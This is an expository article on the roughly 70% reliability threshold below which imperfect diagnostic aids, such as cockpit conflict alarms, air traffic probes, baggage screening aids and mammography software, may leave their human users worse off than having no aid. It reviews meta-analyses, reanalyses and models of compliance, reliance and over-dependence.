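# The 70% threshold: when an imperfect automated aid is worse than none

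## The 2007 finding and the case for a floor near 70%

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled experiments on people using fallible warning and diagnosis systems. They estimated that a system correct less than about 70% of the time leaves its user worse off than having no system, while one correct 75% of the time can still help on average.

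Systems of this kind are diagnostic aids, which assess whether a condition is present and report the result to a person who can also inspect the evidence. Examples include software that warns an air traffic controller of two converging aircraft and software that marks possible weapons in X-ray images of luggage. The controller and the screener see the same radar picture or X-ray image that the software analyzes, and they make the final decision.

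Better engineering can reduce the errors of such aids but not remove them. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into a Multi-Task Situations*, a dissertation on cockpit alarms, explains why, using collision warnings as an example. A warning is a forecast, and wind shifts, turbulence or a pilot's change of course can make it wrong. The further ahead the system predicts, the more often it errs. If it predicted only a moment ahead, it could be perfectly accurate, but the pilot would have no time to turn away. Medical alerts have a different problem, because the data behind them are often ambiguous to begin with. Anyone who designs or buys an aid therefore has to decide how much error is tolerable.

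### Counting an aid's errors

Wickens and Dixon measured error with the vocabulary of signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty. There are four possible outcomes. When the condition is present, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When it is absent, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. Reliability is the share of all cases, alarms and silences together, in which the aid is right:

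reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / (hits + correct rejections + misses + false alarms)

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots steered a cursor with a joystick while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles of their own. An alarm helped them with the traffic. Across 80 aircraft, it performed as follows:

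| | Conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 36 hits | 10 false alarms |
| Silence | 10 misses | 24 correct rejections |

The aid was right 60 times out of 80, so its reliability was 75%.

Sensitivity, which psychologists write as d′ ("d-prime"), is how well an aid or a person tells the condition from its absence, however readily they say yes. The pilots' alarm sounded for 78% of the conflicts and 29% of the harmless aircraft. Converting each percentage into a position on the standard bell curve and taking the distance between the two positions gives a d′ of 1.33. An alarm that sounded for the same percentage of conflicts and harmless aircraft would have a d′ of zero, whatever that percentage was. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on how people adapt to fallible aids, Schuler (2024) puts near-perfect discrimination at a d′ of about 5.

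How readily an alarm sounds is a separate property, which the designer controls by setting the threshold, the amount of evidence needed to trigger the alarm. In a second experiment, Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold. Misses fell from 10 to 4 and false alarms rose from 10 to 16, while reliability stayed at 75%.

The base rate, meaning how often the condition occurs among all cases, also affects how likely an alarm is to be true. More than half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflicting path, but real conflicts are rare. Suppose that only 50 aircraft in 1,000 were in conflict and the first alarm kept its hit rate of 78% and its false-alarm rate of 29%. It would produce about 39 true alarms and about 280 false ones. Its reliability would still be about 71%, but its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, would be one in eight. Wickens and Colcombe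 mention air traffic systems in which well over half of the alarms may be false.

### From 35 comparisons to one line

*Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), gives the fullest account of how Wickens and Dixon derived a percentage from the experiments. A study had to meet four conditions to be included in the analysis. Its participants had all the raw data in front of them, with or without the aid, so the aid had no information they lacked. It included a baseline, in which people did the task unaided, and at least one condition with an imperfect aid. It described the aid's output in enough detail for a reader to compute the aid's reliability. And the participants had experienced the aid's errors in training or had at least been told that it was imperfect.

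The last condition excludes a different effect, the shock people feel when a system they thought was flawless first fails. It also makes the result harder to explain away, because everyone in these experiments knew the aid could be wrong.

Reports differ on how many studies passed. Wickens and Dixon's abstract gives 20, and Schuler repeats that figure, while Rein and colleagues count 16. All agree that the calculation used 35 comparisons between an aided condition and a baseline. That is about two per study, because many experimenters tried several levels of reliability or workload, or measured both errors and response times.

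Each comparison then received an impact score of +1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it (p < 0.05), −1 if they did significantly worse, or 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons, all from studies with more than one level of reliability, scored +2 or −2. For example, if people did significantly worse with an 80%-reliable aid than with none, and significantly worse still with a 60%-reliable aid, the 80% condition would score −1 and the 60% condition −2.

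Finally, Wickens and Dixon fitted a straight line to the 35 points to predict the impact score from reliability. The line sloped upward and crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. This is the crossover point, where aided performance equals the baseline. According to Schuler, reliability accounted for 41% of the variance in the scores. That is a lot for one variable across such a mixed set of experiments, though more than half of the variance is left to other causes.

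The scores record the direction of an effect but not its size, so a slight but significant gain counts as much as an enormous one, and a real loss in a small experiment can be scored as no effect. Rein and colleagues used effect sizes instead and got 65%, with a much wider interval. The confidence interval reflects only uncertainty about where the average line crosses zero. The crossover points for different tasks or people could span a much broader range.

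### Why people do not simply ignore a poor aid

A crossover point seems surprising, because the participants could see the raw data. Someone with a bad aid could have ignored it and done just as well as someone with no aid.

If the condition is present in half of all cases and the aid favors neither answer, an aid with 50% reliability performs at chance, with a sensitivity (d′) of zero. At 65% reliability, d′ is about 0.8, and at 70% it is about 1.05. An aid well below the supposed floor therefore still provides some information, and a person who gave it the right weight would do slightly better with it than alone. People fall below the baseline only if they give the aid too much weight. This is called over-dependence, and it means following the aid where they would have done better alone.

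In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a person who would get 80 right unaided hands 40 over to an aid that is right 65% of the time. The person gets 48 of the remaining 60 right and the aid gets 26 of its 40, so the total falls from 80 to 74.

According to Wickens and Dixon, people rely on a poor diagnostic aid because they are usually busy with something else. Pilots, for example, have to fly as well as watch for traffic. Colcombe describes users as dividing their attention between the raw data behind the alarm and their other tasks, so every look at the raw data takes time from those tasks. People may keep leaving the diagnosis to a poor aid because checking everything themselves would hurt their performance on tasks they care about more.

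The evidence for this is that, in the pooled studies, the aid's reliability affected performance more when workload was high. If people had checked every case themselves, few of the aid's mistakes would have reached the final decision, and it would hardly have mattered whether the aid was right 65% or 85% of the time. The more closely users' results follow the aid's reliability, the more they must be relying on it. Wickens and Dixon concluded that people under heavy workload choose to depend on the aid. The data seem to support the conclusion that they depend on it, but don't show that they choose to, because people with no time left to look at the raw data would produce the same pattern.

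(Correction: the last sentence came out garbled. It should read: "The dependence itself is a fair inference from the data, but 'choose' goes further than the numbers do, since people who have no time left to look at the raw data would produce the same pattern.")

Later in 2007, Wickens and Colcombe restated the idea with a slightly higher figure. They write that when an aid is more reliable than the person using it, the two together do better than the person alone, but not as well as they would if the person always followed the aid. As reliability falls, people depend on the aid less, but not by enough. Below a reliability of about 0.75 (a d′ of 1.35), they may keep depending on advice they would do better to ignore.

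Most of the 35 comparisons measured performance on the task the aid supported, and only some measured the other tasks as well. Schuler reads the synthesis as evidence that people shielded those other tasks from the effects of a poor aid. A pilot might miss a few more warnings but fly more steadily, and whether that is a bad trade depends on what the missed warnings were about. The 70% figure is mainly a floor for diagnosis and a weaker guide to whether the whole job suffers.

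### A number for designers

Engineers had known for years that an aid helps less as its reliability falls but, as Schuler points out, they did not know at what point it becomes worse than no aid. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) argue in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that designers, who usually set the threshold, need to know how the resulting errors will affect users before the system goes into service.

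The FAA had this problem. Its controllers already had a short-range warning system, Conflict Alert, which looks two to three minutes ahead. A second system, Conflict Probe, looks up to 20 minutes ahead, but its warnings appeared only on the assisting controller's screen, and a controller working alone in heavy traffic might hardly glance at them. Moving the warnings to the main radar display would fix that, but controllers generally thought the system gave far too many false alerts, and the FAA feared that it would distract them. Rein and colleagues therefore looked for a level of accuracy below which the system would do harm.

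A general floor would be useful because trials with trained controllers are slow and expensive, whereas engineers can compute an aid's reliability from recordings. The FAA's engineers shifted the timing of recorded flights until enough of them conflicted, then counted the conflicts the software caught. If 70% holds across tasks, a designer can reject an aid that falls below it before testing it with controllers. Wickens and Dixon had some reason to think it might hold, because their studies ranged from simulated flight to driving and laboratory search tasks, and a single line fit the results tolerably well. The same line also implied that designers could field aids that were far from perfect, which is the half of the finding emphasized in the paper's title.

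The two authors joked about the number in the title of the 2005 technical report that preceded the paper, *Is There a Magic Number 7 (to the Minus 1)?* The title plays on George Miller's famous 1956 article about the limits of short-term memory, "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two".

Later writers have mostly dropped the question mark, and the figure has risen. In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) gave a 75% threshold and said that conflict detection aids with a reliability of 70–80% still help controllers. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites Wickens and Dixon for a critical threshold "in the range of 70–75%". An aid that is right 72% of the time would pass under one version and fail under the other, but both versions fit inside the original interval of 63% to 77%,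 so the 2007 data cannot settle which is correct.

Researchers also compare their own results with the 70% figure. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people looked for faults using an AI system that was right only 70% of the time. The version with explanations reduced errors compared with unaided inspection, which surprised the researchers, and they cited Wickens and Dixon to explain why. The version without explanations made no detectable difference, as one would expect of an aid at the crossover point.

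## The case that no single percentage marks the floor

Rein and colleagues redid the 2007 analysis with stricter methods to find out whether the 70% standard was sound before the FAA held Conflict Probe to it. They estimated 65%, close to the original figure, but very few of the studies behind their estimate found that an imperfect aid did any harm.

They kept nine of the original studies and added three. Some of those they dropped had no unaided condition that matched the aided ones. Others compared the baseline with an average over several levels of reliability, which cannot show what any one level does. The 12 studies gave 34 comparisons. Instead of scoring each comparison by its statistical significance, Rein and colleagues computed an effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference between aided and unaided performance divided by the standard deviation. By convention 0.2 is small and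 0.8 is large, and a negative value means that people did worse with the aid. The best-fitting line was:

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

Ten more percentage points of reliability went with a gain of about 0.7, and the line crossed zero at 65% reliability. To see how far that crossover point could move by chance, Rein and colleagues drew a million random samples from the 34 comparisons and fitted a line to each. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so its lower end is below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions.

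Only two of the 12 studies found people doing worse with an aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar flight simulations. The other ten give no crossover point, because performance with the aid was always at least as good as without it. The original set had the same weakness. By Rein and colleagues' count, only five of its 16 studies showed significantly worse performance with automation, and three of those five lacked a direct comparison with the baseline.

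Aids of almost equal reliability also had very different effects. Aids that were right 67% of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations in a laboratory search task, but by 0.07 for certified air traffic controllers. With aids that were right 64% of the time, people operating simulated drones did worse than the baseline in all four comparisons, by 0.42 to 0.78 standard deviations.

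The 2007 finding that more reliable aids help more is well supported, but the crossover point, where an aid starts to help, is not. The slope stayed significant when Rein and colleagues removed the two most extreme results, which moved the crossover point only to 62%. The old and new confidence intervals overlap between 63% and 72%. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because the two analyses share nine studies, but nothing in the second contradicts the first.

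### One system, two reliabilities

Rein and colleagues then tried to apply the standard to Conflict Probe but could not settle on a figure for its reliability. On recorded traffic from the Washington control center, the best version of the software was right about 96% of the aircraft pairs that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. Controllers would not have worried about many of these pairs, yet giving no alert about them counted as correct. If only hits, misses and false alarms count, the figure falls to 19%.

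The same software scores well above or well below the 70% threshold, depending on which non-events count as cases. The pooled experiments had no common rule for counting them. In some, correct rejections made up as much as 95% of all events, while others did not report any.

Positive predictive value avoids this problem because it doesn't count the times an aid stays silent. For Conflict Probe it was about 20%, or four false alarms for every true one. But across the pooled studies neither positive predictive value nor the hit rate predicted how much an aid helped, so Rein and colleagues could not derive a floor from either.

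### Deriving a floor for a given person

Most participants in the pooled studies were not experts at the task, so they had much more room to improve than experienced controllers have. Rein and colleagues warned that even an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time might make such controllers perform worse.

A recent model of advice-taking makes it possible to calculate how the floor depends on skill. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyzed more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In their model, a person forms a judgement, sees the aid's answer, and reconsiders only if the two disagree. Four quantities determine the result:

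- h is the person's accuracy alone.
- r is the aid's reliability.
- a is the chance that the person takes correct advice when wrong.
- b is the chance that the person takes wrong advice when right.

The person's accuracy with the aid is then:

hr + h(1 − r)(1 − b) + (1 − h)ra

The first term covers the cases that both get right. In the second, the person is right and resists wrong advice, and in the third, the person is wrong and accepts a correction. Compared with working alone, the person gains (1 − h)ra from corrections and loses h(1 − r)b to bad advice. The aid helps if the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when:

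r > hb / (hb + (1 − h)a)

If a equals b, the person cannot tell good advice from bad, and the right-hand side reduces to h, so the floor is the person's own accuracy. How readily they change their mind affects how much they gain or lose, but not where the floor lies. If they accept correct advice more often than wrong advice, the floor drops below their own accuracy.

The table gives the floor for three people and three ways of handling advice. The last column uses the average rates that Berger and colleagues measured. People who were wrong took correct advice 34% of the time, and people who were right took wrong advice 20% of the time.

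| Accuracy alone | Floor if a = b | Floor if a = 0.6, b = 0.3 | Floor if a = 0.34, b = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 54% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 84% |

With the measured rates, Wickens and Dixon's 70% threshold is right for someone who scores 80% alone. It would rule out a useful aid for someone who scores 70%, and allow an aid that makes someone who scores 90% worse. Comparing the rows assumes that skilled people are no better than others at sorting good advice from bad. Consistent with this, Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between high and low performers in how they handled advice.

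The formula also assumes that the person and the aid make their errors independently, but some cases are hard for both. The averages in *Beyond AI advice* imply that people working alone were right about 73% of the time when the AI was right, but only about 57% of the time when it was wrong. Shared errors reduce the cases where the aid could correct the person and the cases where it could mislead them by the same amount. Someone who takes correct advice more readily than wrong advice loses more from this than they gain, so their floor rises. With shared errors on this scale, the 54% in the table would rise only to about 56%.

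A more serious omission is the effect of divided attention on accuracy. In the formula, a person who rejects the advice is as accurate as if they had never seen it. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989) gives an example in which considering the advice takes time. A person who is right 60% of the time has an aid that is right 70% of the time, and accepts half of its advice, regardless of whether the advice is correct. After rejecting advice, the person has less time for the problem and is right only 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, which is lower than the 60% the person would achieve alone, even though the aid is more accurate than the person.

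In a second version of the example, the person accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, and accuracy rises to 66%. The drop to 40% is an assumption, and the real drop could be much smaller. But any drop raises the floor, and it is likely to be largest for the busy operators Wickens and Dixon had in mind.

### How much a 70% aid can add

A floor shows where harm begins, but a designer also needs to know how much an aid could help someone who used it perfectly. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated this upper limit for aids that give only a yes or a no. They found that a simple formula approximates it closely, where dH is the person's sensitivity and dA is the aid's:

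best combined d′ = √(dH² + dA² − 0.3·dH·dA)

Without the last term, this is the standard result for two independent observers who pool all their evidence. The last term accounts for what is lost when the aid reduces its evidence to a yes or no.

Suppose again that the condition is present in half of all cases and that neither the person nor the aid is biased toward one answer. An aid with 70% reliability has a d′ of about 1.05, and a person who is right 60% of the time has a d′ of about 0.51. Together they can reach a d′ of 1.09, which corresponds to 71% accuracy. That is 11 points better than the person alone, but only one point better than the aid alone. Someone who is right 93% of the time has a d′ of about 2.95, which the same aid can raise only to 2.98, a gain in accuracy of about a fifth of a percentage point.

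The expert therefore gains almost nothing from this aid and can lose a good deal by giving it too much weight. The experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review suggest that people do overweight poor aids. Participants kept responding to warnings unrelated to the state of the system, though they gave good aids too little weight. Like the break-even formula, Meyer and Kuchar's calculation leaves out workload. They note that an aid that doesn't improve accuracy may still be worth having if it saves effort.

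A study of baggage screening fits the predicted pattern. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students looked for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images. About half of each group had an aid that was 75% reliable. It never missed a weapon, but it sometimes flagged a harmless bag or marked the wrong item.

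The students' d′ was 1.15 without the aid and 1.49 with it. The screeners' was 2.29 without it and 2.33 with it. According to Meyer and Kuchar's formula, an aid of this reliability with evenly balanced errors could add at most about 0.5 to the students' d′ and 0.2 to the screeners'.

The difference between the two gains fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060), but it was clearer when Chavaillaz and colleagues measured whether people marked the right spot. Students located 42% of the weapons without the aid and 57% with it, while screeners went from 74% to 78% (p = 0.009 for the difference between the groups).

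Chavaillaz and colleagues excluded one student who performed very poorly, leaving only 15 people in each condition. Three of the 15 screeners who had the aid kept it switched off throughout. Guns and knives are also fairly easy for professionals to spot. The experiment shows that the aid's benefit shrinks with skill, but it does not locate a higher floor for experts, because the aid did not make the screeners worse.

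A harder task lowers unaided accuracy, so an aid should have more room to help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with students who sorted shapes into circles and ellipses, some easy to tell apart and some nearly alike. The students had advice that was right 82% of the time, advice that was right 50% of the time, or no advice. When the three conditions appeared in random order, the 82% aid improved accuracy on the difficult shapes but made no significant difference on the easy ones. An earlier experiment with a separate session for each condition found a similar pattern, but the differences were only one or two percentage points.

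The 50% aid was far below any proposed floor, yet it did not significantly reduce accuracy in either experiment. The students had no second task to attend to. They also received feedback after every trial, and each aid had its own avatar, so a bad one was easy to recognize and ignore. However, they responded more slowly with the 50% aid than with no aid. When the conditions were mixed, even the 82% aid slowed people down slightly, although it improved their accuracy on the difficult shapes. Whether it was above the crossover point therefore depended on whether performance was measured by accuracy or speed.

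### When the person and the aid share evidence

Meyer and Kuchar's formula assumes that the aid's information is independent of the person's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when it is not. In its model, a person and an AI system each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging a set of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

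Someone who knew how much the AI's information overlapped with their own could allow for it, and access to the AI would never make their estimates worse. But in experiments, people often treat related sources as independent, a mistake called correlation neglect. A doctor who has already taken a test result into account might count it twice by treating an AI's matching diagnosis, based on the same result, as a second opinion.

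Amin and colleagues measure the strength of each source by its precision, the inverse of the variance of its errors. Let τH be the precision of the person's own information, τA that of the AI's, and τ0 that of whatever was known beforehand. If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI improves the person's estimates. If it is above one half, the AI helps only when:

τA > (2λ − 1)(τ0 + τH)

Suppose τ0 and τH both equal 1. The AI must then be at least 40% as precise as the person to avoid doing harm when the overlap is 0.6, and at least 80% as precise when it is 0.7. Above 0.75, the person with the AI never does better than the more precise of the two would alone. The threshold also rises with τH, so a more expert person needs a stronger AI.

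The people in this model know exactly how accurate the AI is and have time to consider everything. Their only mistake is about where its information comes from, so they are not over-dependent in the usual sense, and teaching users an aid's true reliability would not remove the harm. The result is purely theoretical, though, and its thresholds do not convert directly into a percentage of correct alarms because it concerns estimates of a quantity.

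In all the studies behind the 70% figure, the aid had no information that the participants lacked. When someone has studied all the raw data, their information overlaps almost completely with such an aid's, and the model predicts the most harm. A busy pilot who has not yet looked at the traffic display has little overlap with the aid, so even a weak one can help. An aid with its own sensors or records also overlaps less with its user, and it might be useful at a reliability well below 70%.

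## Misses, false alarms and how people come to depend on an aid

Reliability counts a miss and a false alarm as equal mistakes. When faults are rare, this can make a useless aid look better than a useful one. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 machine parts are faulty, and that an aid catches 90% of the faulty parts but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

| | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 99 |
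| Silence | 1 | 891 |

The aid is right about 900 parts, so its reliability is 90%. But only 9 of its 108 alarms are true, a positive predictive value of 8%, while 891 of its 892 silences are correct. A broken aid that never gave an alarm would find no faults but would still be 99% reliable, because it would be right about all 990 sound parts.

Counting the times when Conflict Probe correctly gave no alert inflated its reliability in the same way, and obscured most of the FAA engineers' progress. On the Washington traffic, Rein and colleagues found that the best software changes raised reliability only from 92% to 96%. The same changes cut false alarms from about nine to about four for each true one, a difference that a controller would notice at once.

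### Two ways of depending on an aid

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer argued that people respond to an aid's alarms and to its silence in separate ways. Compliance is acting on the aid when it gives an alarm, and reliance is taking no action when it is silent.

False alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. After many false alarms, people respond to alarms late or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. After many misses, people stop treating silence as a sign that all is well, so they keep checking the raw data and have less attention for their other work. If compliance and reliance are independent, a designer who moves the alarm threshold is choosing which one to weaken.

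Dixon and Wickens looked for this pattern in a drone simulation study published in 2006. Pilots steered the drone between waypoints, searched the ground for targets and watched four gauges for system failures. An alarm helped them with the gauges. According to Schuler, there were ten failures, and the experimenters added either five false alarms or five misses. Extra misses affected only reliance. Extra false alarms seemed to affect both compliance and reliance, but Dixon and colleagues later judged that the measures of the pilots' other tasks had been too insensitive to be conclusive.

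In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of the experiment with 39 student pilots and tracked their eyes. Two groups had aids described as 60% reliable. Over ten failures, one aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other missed three failures and gave one false alarm. "High workload" in the table means the failure came while the pilot was inspecting a target.

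| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the gauges, low workload | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

As Meyer's theory predicts, pilots with the miss-prone aid watched the gauges even more than pilots with no aid, but when an alarm sounded they looked as promptly as if the aid were perfect. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look, and Wickens and colleagues estimate that they then spent another 7.5 seconds checking that the alarm was true. The theory does not explain why they also watched the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid, even though their aid announced nine out of ten failures.

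The same aids helped or harmed depending on workload. When pilots had little else to do, every group caught every failure, and both imperfect aids more than halved the response time. Under high workload, pilots with either imperfect aid caught far fewer failures than pilots with none. Each pilot faced only ten failures, so the detection rates are rough, but the drop is large.

### Two aids that were both right 60% of the time

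Dixon and colleagues then ran an experiment with many more errors and a more sensitive measure of the second task. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target while they monitored a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They added the thousands shown by a bar to the hundreds shown by a needle, and pressed a key if the total fell outside a permitted range. After 20 practice trials they did 80 more, each lasting 30 seconds, and the gauge left the permitted range in half of them.

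One group of students had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids with opposite faults:

| | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone aid | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Miss-prone aid | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 |

Both aids were right in 48 of 80 trials. The false-alarm-prone aid was never wrong when silent, and the miss-prone aid was never wrong when it gave an alarm. Each aid gave its always-correct response in 8 trials, and in the other 72 it was right only 40 times. The students knew beforehand which kind of error to expect, so in principle they could have got equal help from either aid.

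Neither imperfect aid improved the students' detection of failures. Their d′ was 3.03 without an aid, 2.61 with the miss-prone aid and 2.04 with the false-alarm-prone aid. Only the drop with the false-alarm-prone aid was significant. The average response took 0.82 seconds without an aid, 0.88 with the miss-prone aid and 1.91 with the false-alarm-prone one. Even the perfect aid did not significantly improve d′, which was 3.20, though it halved the response time.

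Tracking also suffered. The mean error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, although a gap that size could easily arise by chance in groups of about eight. The technical report gives a mean error of 98 with no aid and 131 with the perfect aid, yet says that the perfect aid may have improved tracking, so the two numbers seem to be swapped. Either way, both are well below the errors with the imperfect aids.

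Dixon and colleagues measured tracking only in the opening seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. At that point, students with the false-alarm-prone aid had no need to look at the gauge, because their aid never missed a failure. Their poor tracking suggests they looked anyway, so false alarms had weakened reliance as well as compliance. Misses left compliance intact, as students responded to the miss-prone aid's alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect aid.

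Students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it missed, so they must have been reading the gauge themselves. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid were slow to act on alarms, as if they distrusted them, but still accepted 35% of the false ones. Someone with the unaided group's d′ and no bias toward either answer would wrongly report a failure in only about 6% of trials without one, so the alarms were misleading these students.

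There are several possible reasons why false alarms did more damage. The false-alarm-prone aid interrupted its users 72 times, compared with 8 for the miss-prone aid. A false alarm is also obvious as soon as the person checks it, whereas a miss may go unnoticed until the end of the trial, so false alarms may harm an aid's reputation more. The students answered more slowly, which counts against another explanation Dixon and colleagues considered, that students were glancing at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. Such preparation should have made them faster.

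In the FAA's analysis, only this experiment and the 2006 drone study found harm, and the two largest losses came from the false-alarm-prone aid. Across the pooled studies, aids with higher false-alarm rates tended to help less. That trend reversed when Rein and colleagues removed four extreme results, two of them from this aid, but neither trend was statistically significant. The claim that false alarms are worse than misses therefore depends heavily on results from an aid that sounded in 80% of the trials where nothing was wrong.

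### When more false alarms helped

The cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe suggest the opposite. Their two alarms were equally reliable, but the second made fewer misses and more false alarms. Pilots with the second alarm were much better at telling conflicts from harmless aircraft (d′ of 3.38 versus 1.89) and steered more accurately (mean tracking error of 245 versus 274). Because they had fewer misses to fear, they could go longer without checking the traffic display. They showed a small cry-wolf effect, responding about a second later when the steering was easy.

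The cockpit alarm and the students' gauge both gave many false alarms, but the cockpit alarm was right more often. In the cockpit, 42 of the 58 alarms were true, and the alarm sounded for fewer than half of the harmless aircraft. With the students' gauge, only 40 of 72 alarms were true.

Pilots could also benefit from waiting, because two aircraft on a possible collision course become easier to judge as they get closer. Wickens and Colcombe think this accounts for part of the gain in accuracy. The students had no comparable benefit, because a failed gauge stayed out of range.

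The cockpit result is also less secure than the size of the gain suggests. A different group of 12 pilots tested each alarm, and the second alarm had a slightly higher d′. Wickens and Colcombe doubt that this small advantage could explain such a large improvement, and admit that they cannot explain much of it. They had no unaided group, so they could not determine whether either alarm was better than none. They favor a low threshold, but warn against extending the result to systems in which most alarms are false.

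A wider set of studies supports the idea that people respond to how often an alarm or a silence turns out to be right. Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with an aid for one of them, and distinguished between following the aid blindly and checking the evidence first. People followed alarms blindly about 7 points more often when the share of alarms that were correct (the positive predictive value) was 10 percentage points higher, and followed silences blindly about 9 points more often when the share of silences that were correct was 10 points higher. These two rates of increase did not differ significantly.

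People also checked less as the aid improved. In Schuler's data, checking and blind following become equally common when about 70% of alarms, or 60% of silences, are correct. He notes that this is close to Wickens and Dixon's threshold, but the resemblance may be a coincidence. His figures are for predictive value rather than reliability, and the rates of checking come from only three studies for alarms and two for silences. They also show where people change what they do, which may not be where an aid starts to harm them.

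In one experiment that Schuler reviews, Gérard and Manzey found that blind compliance fell by about 25% when the share of alarms that were true dropped from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance fell by as much when the share of silences that were correct dropped only from 98% to 93%. They concluded that people are especially anxious not to overlook a real problem. But the two error rates rose by similar factors, with false alarms going from 10% to 30% of alarms and wrong silences from 2% to 7% of silences.

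Whether people ignore alarms also depends on whether they can check them. Schuler also describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues with a simulated chemical plant. Participants ignored many alarms when few were true and they could not check them. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. They began ignoring alarms again when their other task became harder.

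### Too little trust and too much

According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), research on diagnostic aids shows that people depend more on better aids, but increase their dependence by less than the improvement justifies. The better the aid, the further they fall short of the best result they could get with it.

In an earlier experiment, students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. The aid, which recommended a direction to turn, was right 87% of the time, but the students followed it only 71% of the time. When they followed it, the ships passed more than twice as far apart. The students had learned a rule of the sea, to turn right and pass behind the other ship. They accepted 89% of the recommendations that agreed with this rule and 63% of those that went against it.

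Pharmer and colleagues then used an aid that took the rule into account and told students so, and compliance rose. Showing the aid's confidence in each recommendation made no difference. On harder problems the aid made more errors, and students trusted and followed it less, even though they might have been expected to want more help with those problems.

People's stated trust in an aid is a poor predictor of how they will use it. A meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which Pharmer and colleagues summarize, found no significant link between how much individuals trusted an aid and how much they depended on it. Changes in an aid's reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence. In an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues that Schuler describes, people's use of an aid rose slowly when its reliability went from 55% to 95%, and fell by more when its reliability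 went from 95% to 55%.

The opposite failing is complacency, in which people check an aid too little because they trust it, and so miss its errors. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Good aids encourage complacency because people who check them usually find that they were right.

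A person can show both failings with a single aid, by depending too little on its alarms and too much on the absence of an alarm. The inspector of machine parts in the earlier example would find that 11 of every 12 alarms were false, and might start to dismiss them. The inspector would also have to examine 892 unflagged parts to find the one fault the aid had missed, and might well stop looking.

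An average can also conceal both failings. Suppose someone follows an aid in 71 cases out of 100, chosen without regard to whether it is right, and the aid is right in 87. On average, that person will reject about 25 correct recommendations and accept about 9 wrong ones. Urging them to trust the aid more would lead them to reject fewer correct recommendations but accept more wrong ones. To reduce both errors, they would have to get better at telling good advice from bad, which the formula from Berger and colleagues expresses as the difference between a and b.

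### Computer-aided reading of mammograms

In breast screening, faults are rare, users are experts and the workload is heavy. Software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray image, and a trained reader decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened have cancer, so most marks are false alarms, and an image without marks is nearly always free of cancer.

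In "How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions" (2013), Andrey Povyakalo, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues reanalyzed a study in which 50 readers had interpreted 180 mammograms both with and without such software. They separated the readers by skill and the cancers by difficulty. The software raised the 44 less skilled readers' detection of 45 relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six most skilled readers' detection of 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points.

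The software had marked most of the easy cancers. The experts plausibly did worse because they took a missing mark as reassurance in cases where they would otherwise have looked harder. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 26 points, and the researchers chose the cutoff between the groups after seeing the data. A third of the images showed cancer, far more than in real screening, where readers have even less reason to doubt an unmarked image.

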